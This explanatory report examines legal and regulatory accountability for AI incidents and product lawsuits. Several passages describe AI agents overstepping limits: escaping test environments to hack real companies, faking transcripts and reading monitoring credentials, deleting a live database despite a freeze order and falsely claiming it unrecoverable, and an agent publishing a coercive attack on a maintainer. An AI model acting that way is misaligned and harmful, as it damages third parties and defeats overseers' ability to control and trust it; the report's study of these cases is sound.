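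The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices similar to California's. To call a practice unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. An attack on another company's servers fits this test less neatly than a misleading advertisement. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, wrote that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years.

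The 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve every relevant record and to stop the kind of tests that had led to the attack until it could show it could control them. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, adds that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. OpenAI could legally have ignored the request to stop testing. The request to keep records carries more weight, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks a penalty in any later lawsuit. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the states wanted OpenAI to keep even the notes its agent had left itself about escaping its controls.

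Most of the other state cases against OpenAI are about what ChatGPT tells its users. New York's subpoena sought records on advertising, user data and protections for minors, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). The Associated Press counts at least eight states with lawsuits over harm to children or dangerous advice. These cases may reveal a lot about how OpenAI weighs safety against growth, but the states have little reason to ask about tests of a model that the public never used.

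Hugging Face could sue for the cost of the break-in, but it has no duty to do so and may prefer to stay on good terms with another company in its industry. Public enforcers can act whether or not it sues. They can also seek an order that protects organisations whose systems the agents have not yet reached, whereas a private claim would mainly concern Hugging Face's own losses.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the July incident?

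Investigations begin after something has become public. Incident-reporting laws are meant to tell the authorities sooner, and California already had one in July. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its penalties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

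1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

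A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and nothing published suggests damage on that scale. OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents, but under the third definition a loss of control counts only if it injures someone.

The fourth definition fits best. Agents faked parts of their records in at least 96 transcripts, and they read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. The exception for evaluations probably would not apply, because ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack its assigned targets, not whether it will deceive OpenAI. OpenAI could still argue that the faked records looked like small trials and did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. A regulator might disagree, since the same agents had broken into another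 company. It is therefore unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report one of the most serious known losses of control over AI agents.

SB 53 covers internal testing. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model, and an incident report must specify whether the incident involved internal use. The only other required contents are the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, so the report would not have had to explain why staff let the tests continue. The public could not have obtained the report through a records request, and the law does not require the developer to warn the victim.

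Other parts of SB 53 may suit the case better. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid materially false statements about it. The framework must cover risks from models used inside the company, including models that evade oversight. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, 400 times the maximum for a violation of the Unfair Competition Law. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, but it makes no separate claim under SB 53. The state might use a breach of SB 53 to show that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful", but it would first have to prove that those policies were part of the framework.

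The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them, keep them secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

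The Act excludes most research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage, so the law probably did not cover it. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been covered only if OpenAI had already put it on the European market. The European Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission would have learned much more by using these powers than from an incident report, but they are hardest to use on a model that exists only inside a laboratory.

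New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply. As amended, it resembles California's law and defines an incident similarly, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting one.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Does it cover internal testing? | Deadline if OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, but its definition of an incident is narrow | 4 August | $1 million per violation |
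| EU AI Act and its code | Duties yes, enforcement from 2 August | Mostly not for unreleased models | 25 July, under the code | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, with a similarly narrow definition | 23 July | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

On 21 July, before any of these deadlines, OpenAI announced its role in the attack. The laws would have made more difference if they had applied to the events of 27 June, when on-call staff found the agents' message board. New York's deadline would then have been 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's 15-day deadline would have been 12 July, the day after it began. But the June discovery probably would not have counted as an incident under either law, because nobody outside OpenAI was known to have suffered harm. Even a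 prompt report might not have stopped the tests, because SB 53 gives California's emergency office no power to halt them.

A more useful rule for a case like this would require a report when agents escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Companies might then flood officials with trivial cases, such as an agent that opens a forbidden web page. To limit this, legislators could require immediate reports only when an agent takes control of a system or enters another organisation's network, and require periodic summaries of the other cases.

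### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several large technology companies, including OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on how they would police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. An outside auditor would go further than SB 53, which makes developers describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an independent audit.

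The accord is voluntary. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An official who suspects a company of ignoring the accord therefore cannot use it to demand the auditor's findings or impose a fine. In Bovens's terms, the companies agreed to explain themselves but gave no forum the power to compel them.

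The accord could still have some legal effect through consumer protection law. If a company falsely tells customers that an outside auditor has checked its controls, the FTC or a state could treat the statement as deceptive. A company that makes no such claims would avoid this risk, so the accord would be easiest to enforce against companies that advertise their compliance.

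## Who answers when someone other than the developer runs the AI agent?

OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face and also ran the test, so California had an obvious company to sue. In other failures in 2025 and 2026, an outside tester, a customer, or a person nobody could identify was running the developer's agent. In such cases, one party may control what the agent can access, another may understand how it behaves, and a third may be the only one able to switch it off.

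### The tests run by Irregular

Irregular is a security company in Tel Aviv that builds simulated computer networks to test how well AI models can hack. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* links Irregular to disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, and to an OpenAI incident separate from the Hugging Face attack. Google's Gemini later turned out to have also entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test.

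In this kind of test, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. As in OpenAI's ExploitGym test, developers switch off some safeguards, so the network needs to be sealed, but Irregular's was connected to the internet. Semafor reports that in one scenario the fictional target's name also matched the domain of a real website.

Anthropic has given the fullest account. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, in which the company found three intrusions by different models:

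- Claude Opus 4.7 entered one company's systems in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four it recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the firm's infrastructure.
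- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

Irregular ran the environment, but Anthropic wrote the instructions. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the data. Anthropic says neither firm knew that the connection was open. Yet Opus 4.7 had concluded in its written reasoning that its target was real, and nobody at either firm had acted on that reasoning, although it was in the records of the runs. Anthropic could also stop the tests, and it halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it started reviewing the records.

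### "Misconfiguration" or "misunderstanding"?

Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. If Irregular had agreed to seal the network but didn't, the mistake was mostly Irregular's. If Irregular normally allowed internet access and Anthropic assumed it didn't, Anthropic gave its models false information without checking it. The instructions the two firms exchanged would probably show which happened, but the public accounts do not include them.

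Anthropic accepts that either firm could have checked the connections, watched the tests live or read the records more thoroughly. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless" post-mortem. Engineers use blameless post-mortems because people describe their mistakes more honestly when they don't fear punishment. The approach is a sensible way to repair a system, but "as if" leaves open who was responsible.

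Meta placed more of the responsibility on its contractor, Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed its model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI also used the word "misconfiguration" about its own incident, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Semafor quotes Irregular's reply that the episode was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That seems right, but it does little to excuse Irregular, because an open connection is easier to check for than an unknown software flaw.

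In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and urged federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. The letter also refers to the models' "successful efforts" to get online, a poor description because the models found the connection already open.

Irregular's role explains how the models got online, but the developers had chosen the contractor and decided which safeguards to remove. Irregular told reporters that the same issue had affected several laboratories, so it looks as though none of these customers had properly checked the connection for themselves.

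### How long the companies took to disclose

| Developer | When the intrusion happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Late July, by Irregular's account | Early August |
| Google | May 2026 | Late July | 18 September |

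Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. They might never have found out if OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had not prompted Anthropic to look.

Anthropic's first review missed a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026). Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant records, but the search overlooked many of them, including those of this intrusion. Staff discovered the gap while assembling material for METR, which had also helped review the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic blamed its hurry to publish and admitted that it had trusted Claude's statements too readily. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

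The outside review was useful even before it properly began, because Anthropic had to organize its evidence for someone else. METR will have eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. These terms are broader than those OpenAI set for its reviewers, although any extension still requires Anthropic's agreement.

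Google said nothing publicly about the intrusions for about seven weeks after Irregular told it about them. It disclosed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google said disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it detected its mistake. It compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems.

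The comparison to a bug bounty is weak because a company that runs one has invited people to test its systems and set rules for them. These three companies had done neither, and they could not have heard from Google until about two months after the intrusions. Google has a better point when it says its model stopped, since Opus 4.7 did not. Google security executive Heather Adkins says in Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google made sure the three companies knew about the intrusions. Google would not name the companies, which may protect them, but it also declined to say which version of Gemini was involved.

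Less is known about what happened to the company that Meta's model entered. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the company's internal systems. Meta would not give NPR further details, according to an interview carried by WUWM (2026).

Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests. Irregular's customers can demand changes like this and take their business elsewhere if it refuses. The companies whose systems the models entered could not put that kind of pressure on Irregular.

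### When the tester is the government

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run.

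Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. That figure is a poor guide to how often the model would overstep elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

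It is much easier to say who was in charge here than in the Irregular tests. AISI ran the machines, opened the internet connection on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It could also stop the agents, and did so within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July. But it learned of the problem late. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

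There is a reasonable argument for testing models under permissive conditions, since a government that tests only restricted models may underestimate what a criminal could do with an unrestricted one. AISI says open internet access had been common practice, but it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The first unsanctioned action also came four days after OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

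Anthropic also owes an explanation, because AISI had removed the filters around Mythos 5 but not the training meant to make it behave well, and nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. A developer remains responsible for how an agent was trained to act, even when a tester is responsible for letting it reach the public.

AISI wrote the first account of its own failure, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done, and it plans a review by METR. Unlike the two companies, AISI is part of a government department, so Parliament can question the minister responsible and call officials to give evidence.

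### Replit and the deleted database

The American company Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was using it to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent still deleted his live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

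Lemkin described all this publicly as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem. He also said Replit would separate customers' test databases from their live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing anything.

Lemkin had the authority to stop the agent but no reliable way to do so. The agent could fail to follow his instruction, and nothing in the product blocked the deletion. One can fault him for trusting a new tool with data he cared about, but Replit had decided to give an agent that was still building an application access to the live database, and its first fix was to change that.

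### Kiro and "user error"

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a coding agent called Kiro and uses it internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after its engineers let Kiro make changes to a system. The newspaper's sources said the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment.

Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption had affected one service, a tool for tracking spending, in one region. According to Amazon, Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool, or by hand.

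Whether it is fair to blame a failure on "user error" depends largely on the agent's permissions, which determine what it can read, change or delete. Suppose a customer asks an agent to fix a slow report. If the agent can only read the data, the worst result is bad advice. If it can change a test copy, it may ruin the copy. If it can delete the live database, it could destroy every record. The customer makes the same request each time, so whoever set the permissions had more influence over the possible damage.

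The label is fair if users either chose the permissions or knew what they allowed, could have chosen narrower ones, and had a chance to refuse the destructive step.

| Question | Replit | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the agent's access? | Replit, through the design of its product | Someone at AWS; Amazon did not say who |
| Did the user understand how far it reached? | Lemkin thought he had frozen all changes | Doubtful, since it was broader than expected |
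| Was a narrower setting available? | Replit added a separate test database afterwards | Yes, according to Amazon |
| Did anyone have to approve the deletion? | No technical check required it | The Financial Times reported that no second person had to; AWS later made peer review compulsory |

"User error" would plainly be the wrong description of the Replit failure. It may be partly right for Kiro, if the engineer knowingly gave the agent too many permissions or approved its plan without properly reviewing it. If an administrator had granted the excess permissions months earlier, that mistake was the administrator's.

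Amazon is right that an account with too many permissions is dangerous no matter who uses it, but a human engineer with the same account might not have deleted the environment. The permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why Kiro chose it. Amazon built Kiro, so it should answer for that choice.

The user worked for Amazon, so calling the failure user error moves responsibility from one part of the company to another. That may matter to a customer deciding whether to buy Kiro, but not to one whose service was down, because AWS owed them the service regardless of which employee or program interrupted it.

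### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

OpenClaw is free software that lets anyone run an AI agent on their own computer, using models from various companies. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project was keeping such simple tasks for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

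A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2026) describes the attack as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. Nguyen and colleagues applied their framework for unaccountability to the case and found that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent had written the attack.

Shambaugh could reply to the agent, and it posted an apology, but apologising has no consequences for software. The agent had a human-sounding identity on GitHub, X and its own blog, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. According to Nguyen and colleagues, these comments appeared mainly in discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog.

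Nobody else was a good substitute for the operator:

- OpenClaw's developers distribute it under a licence that disclaims liability, and they could not switch off a copy running on a stranger's machine. They did write its default settings, which include the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone".
- The companies whose models powered the agent might each have seen only part of what it did. The operator later claimed to have switched between several of them.
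- GitHub could close the agent's account. Its terms require a human to take responsibility for an automated account, but a person can open one with little more than an email address.

A court might have helped Shambaugh. In the United States, someone who believes an anonymous writer has defamed them can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a judge to order internet companies to hand over account records. Such a suit costs money and takes months, and the records may lead only to a disposable email address. Shambaugh would also have had to show that the post contained false statements of fact, not just insulting opinions.

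About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment to find out whether it could contribute to scientific software. They said they had supervised it very little, had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it appeared. They also released the agent's personality file, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not back down.

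If that account is true, the operator had the access and the power to stop the agent but chose not to know what it was doing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the agent went from the rejected code to the published attack faster than a human overseer could intervene. But this was because of how the operator had set it up, and they could have required the agent to wait for approval before publishing anything. Shambaugh noted that the operator also never explained why they had left it running for six days after the attack.

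No one could check the operator's story. The operator chose which questions to answer, did not reveal their identity to Shambaugh, and faced no visible consequences. In Bovens's terms, the operator was providing information rather than being held accountable, because Shambaugh had no way to press for more.

### What the injured parties obtained

None of these cases is known to have led to a fine or an award of damages, though the people and organisations affected did get other things.

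| Injured party | Known remedy | Why they got it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Anthropic's and Google's models entered | A warning, and in at least two of Anthropic's cases help with repairs | Anthropic searched its own test records, and Irregular alerted Google; both developers say they then informed the companies |
| Company that Meta's model entered | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| People and projects targeted in AISI's test | AISI and GitHub notified the users the agent had contacted and removed what it had left behind | AISI found the activity itself and could be identified |
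| Jason Lemkin | Restored data, the offer of a refund and changes to the product | He was a paying customer with a large audience |
| AWS customers | Restored service; no compensation announced | AWS had to provide the service |
| Scott Shambaugh | An anonymous explanation; the agent eventually stopped | The operator volunteered it |

Lemkin did best, although his loss turned out to be temporary. He knew which company to complain to, and that company wanted to keep its customers. The companies in the Irregular tests were arguably harmed more, since strangers' software had been inside their systems, but most of what they got depended on the developers' goodwill. Once told, they at least knew which wealthy companies they could sue.

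The AISI and OpenClaw cases are the most alike, because in both an agent acted against volunteers who maintain free software. AISI, a public body, traced its agent's activity, contacted the volunteers and explained itself in a published report. In the OpenClaw case, Shambaugh had to investigate the attack on him largely by himself.

Shambaugh got a much quicker result from an identifiable publisher. Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran a story about the attack with quotations from him that an AI tool had invented. He objected, and within days the site withdrew the story and its editor apologised.

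Platforms could narrow that difference by verifying who operates an automated account and keeping the name private unless a court orders its release. Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous, and one determined to hide would use a stolen identity or a platform with looser rules. But Rathbun's operator eventually wrote to Shambaugh unprompted, which suggests they were not that determined. They might well have supervised the agent more closely if GitHub had known their name.

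## What do private lawsuits establish about responsibility?

Some of the people and organisations harmed by those agents could still sue for damages without waiting for a regulator to act. A private lawsuit would also let them demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But most lawsuits end before a court decides who was responsible.

Of three American lawsuits over deaths, one reached a jury verdict (*Benavides v. Tesla*), and in another the two sides agreed to settle before trial (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). In the third, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the two sides still dispute almost everything.

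### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, where Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing. She died at 22, and he survived with severe injuries.

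McGee admitted that his phone had distracted him, and he settled with Angulo and Benavides's family before the trial. They continued to sue Tesla, claiming that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Tesla argued that the car had no defect, that the company had given extensive warnings and that McGee alone caused the crash, and it repeated these arguments in a motion after the trial (Tesla, 2025).

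Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never chosen to rely on the system. In August 2025 the jury in their case found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver, McGee, 67 per cent.

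No jury ever divided blame between Uber and Rafaela Vasquez in this way, although she too was a distracted driver supervising an automated system. The Florida jury showed that a company can share the blame even when the driver bears most of it. Its percentages are hard to interpret because juries don't publish their reasons. Another jury might have heard the same evidence and chosen 15 per cent or 50, and no other court has to follow this verdict.

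### How the jury's award adds up

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, or $42.6 million together. That is 33 per cent of the total, so the jury must have valued their losses at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla does not owe the remaining $86 million, roughly.

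The jury then ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate for a loss. They make up about 82 per cent of the $242.6 million Tesla owes.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded against it. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla also bases this limit on a pre-trial agreement. The limit would reduce the award only if the court multiplied Tesla's own share of the compensation, because three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

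| Possible result of the appeal | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| Total losses cut to $69 million, with the three-times limit | $22.8 million | $68.3 million | $91.1 million |
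| The court rules that Tesla is not liable | None | None | None |

Tesla has asked for each of the reductions in the table. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or apply the three-times limit, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

Business groups say the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The business groups have a point if large punitive awards discourage companies from selling systems that prevent more crashes than they cause. Their argument is weaker against the $42.6 million in compensatory damages, because if Tesla's design helped cause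 the crash and Tesla paid nothing, two bystanders would bear part of the cost of its innovation.

The main dispute is still about McGee. The plaintiffs say Tesla misled him about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla says his recklessness caused the crash. On 9 November 2026, it was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

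### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash might have had a much weaker case without evidence that they had to recover themselves. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have key data showing how the crash unfolded. The plaintiffs had a chip from the car, so they hired a hacker known online for extracting data from damaged Teslas.

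Within minutes of opening a copy of a chip's contents, a hacker found crash data that was marked for deletion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025). Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

The plaintiffs could not have relied on Tesla's answer, whether Tesla hid the data or lost track of it. A court can order a company to hand over what it has, but the order doesn't help much if the company says it has nothing and nobody can check. The Benavides plaintiffs could check because part of the evidence was in a wrecked car. Someone suing over a chatbot may have the conversations, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada, but the records of how the company designed and tested the chatbot are on the company's systems.

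Tesla now argues that the judge should not have let the jury hear the evidence about the data. The argument has some merit, because a company can mishandle its records after a crash without having sold a defective car. But the recovered data was also evidence about the crash itself, so excluding all of it would have been hard to justify.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or real people. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of the chatbots and died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had hired the two founders.

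Garcia claimed that the company failed to prevent her son from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, which led him to withdraw from his family. She also claimed that the app did not respond adequately when he spoke of harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). She testified to Congress that the app had no way to alert an adult, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*.

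The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what the chatbot wrote. That protection would have made it much harder for Garcia to win damages for those words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not yet ready to treat the chatbot's words as speech, and she let the case continue, including the claims against Google. She also accepted that the app could be a product under liability law, to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

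*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) sets out the main arguments over whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Courts have traditionally asked whether a speaker intended to convey a particular message. A chatbot's developer doesn't know what words it will produce, so it is hard to call them the developer's message. The arguments for protection are that people have a right to receive speech as well as to produce it, and that companies make editorial choices when they shape a model's answers. Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines could not be responsible for what the machines do, because the machines are unpredictable. In a case like Garcia's, that unpredictability could also prevent the maker from using free speech as a defence.

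Conway declined to decide so early in the case whether chatbot output is protected. Hilbert acknowledges this but still overstates what such rulings establish. For instance, he writes that a company "was held liable" in *Mobley v. Workday*, although no court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

### What the settlement left open

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants. Duffy reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms.

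Because the parties agreed to settle, no jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective, whether it contributed to Sewell's death, or how much of the responsibility was Google's. Another case will have to resolve the question about speech that Conway left open. The public also doesn't know how much the families were to receive, what Google's share was, or whether any defendant promised to change anything. The settlement is weak evidence of fault, because a company may settle either because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more than the settlement even if it won.

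Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed legal expenses and the high price of computing power and AI staff, and said it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. CNA still called the company's settlements with five families "preliminary". Any families the company had not yet paid may have to claim alongside its other creditors, although Google or insurers could cover some of what they are owed.

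Before filing for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Character.AI had agreed to license technology to Disney for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Disney had already hired most of Character.AI's staff. Under a draft order described in *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026), the lawsuits would stay with the old company. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances".

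Bankruptcy law allows such sales because buyers pay more for assets that don't come with lawsuits, and the extra money can go to creditors, including injured people. In this case there may be little to share. Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that by December 2026 the company was seeking approval for two sales worth $44.7 million in total, which several state attorneys general opposed. Google had paid about 60 times as much in 2024, when it licensed the technology and hired the founders. The lawsuits probably contributed to Character Technologies' bankruptcy, but no court found the company responsible for a death.

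### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They claimed that ChatGPT was defectively designed and had encouraged him, and they accused OpenAI of "failing to warn parents about known dangers".

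The two claims need different evidence. To prove a design defect in California, a family can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design helped cause the harm. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Raines could argue that a safer chatbot would have ended such conversations or brought in a person. To prove a failure to warn, they must show that OpenAI knew or should have known of a danger that users and parents would not recognise, and that a warning would have made a difference.

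OpenAI answered in November 2025, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and at least partly blamed his "misuse" of the product. It pointed out that its terms of use forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of factual information. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, long before he used it, and that people close to him had ignored his requests for help.

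Adam's history could matter a great deal to the question of cause, but it would not settle it, because a product can make an existing danger worse, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be vulnerable.

The terms of use are a weaker defence. In California, misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, though foreseeable misuse may reduce the damages. OpenAI showed that it had foreseen requests for advice about self-harm by forbidding them. The warning about factual information also fits the case poorly, since the family's main complaint is not that ChatGPT got its facts wrong. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

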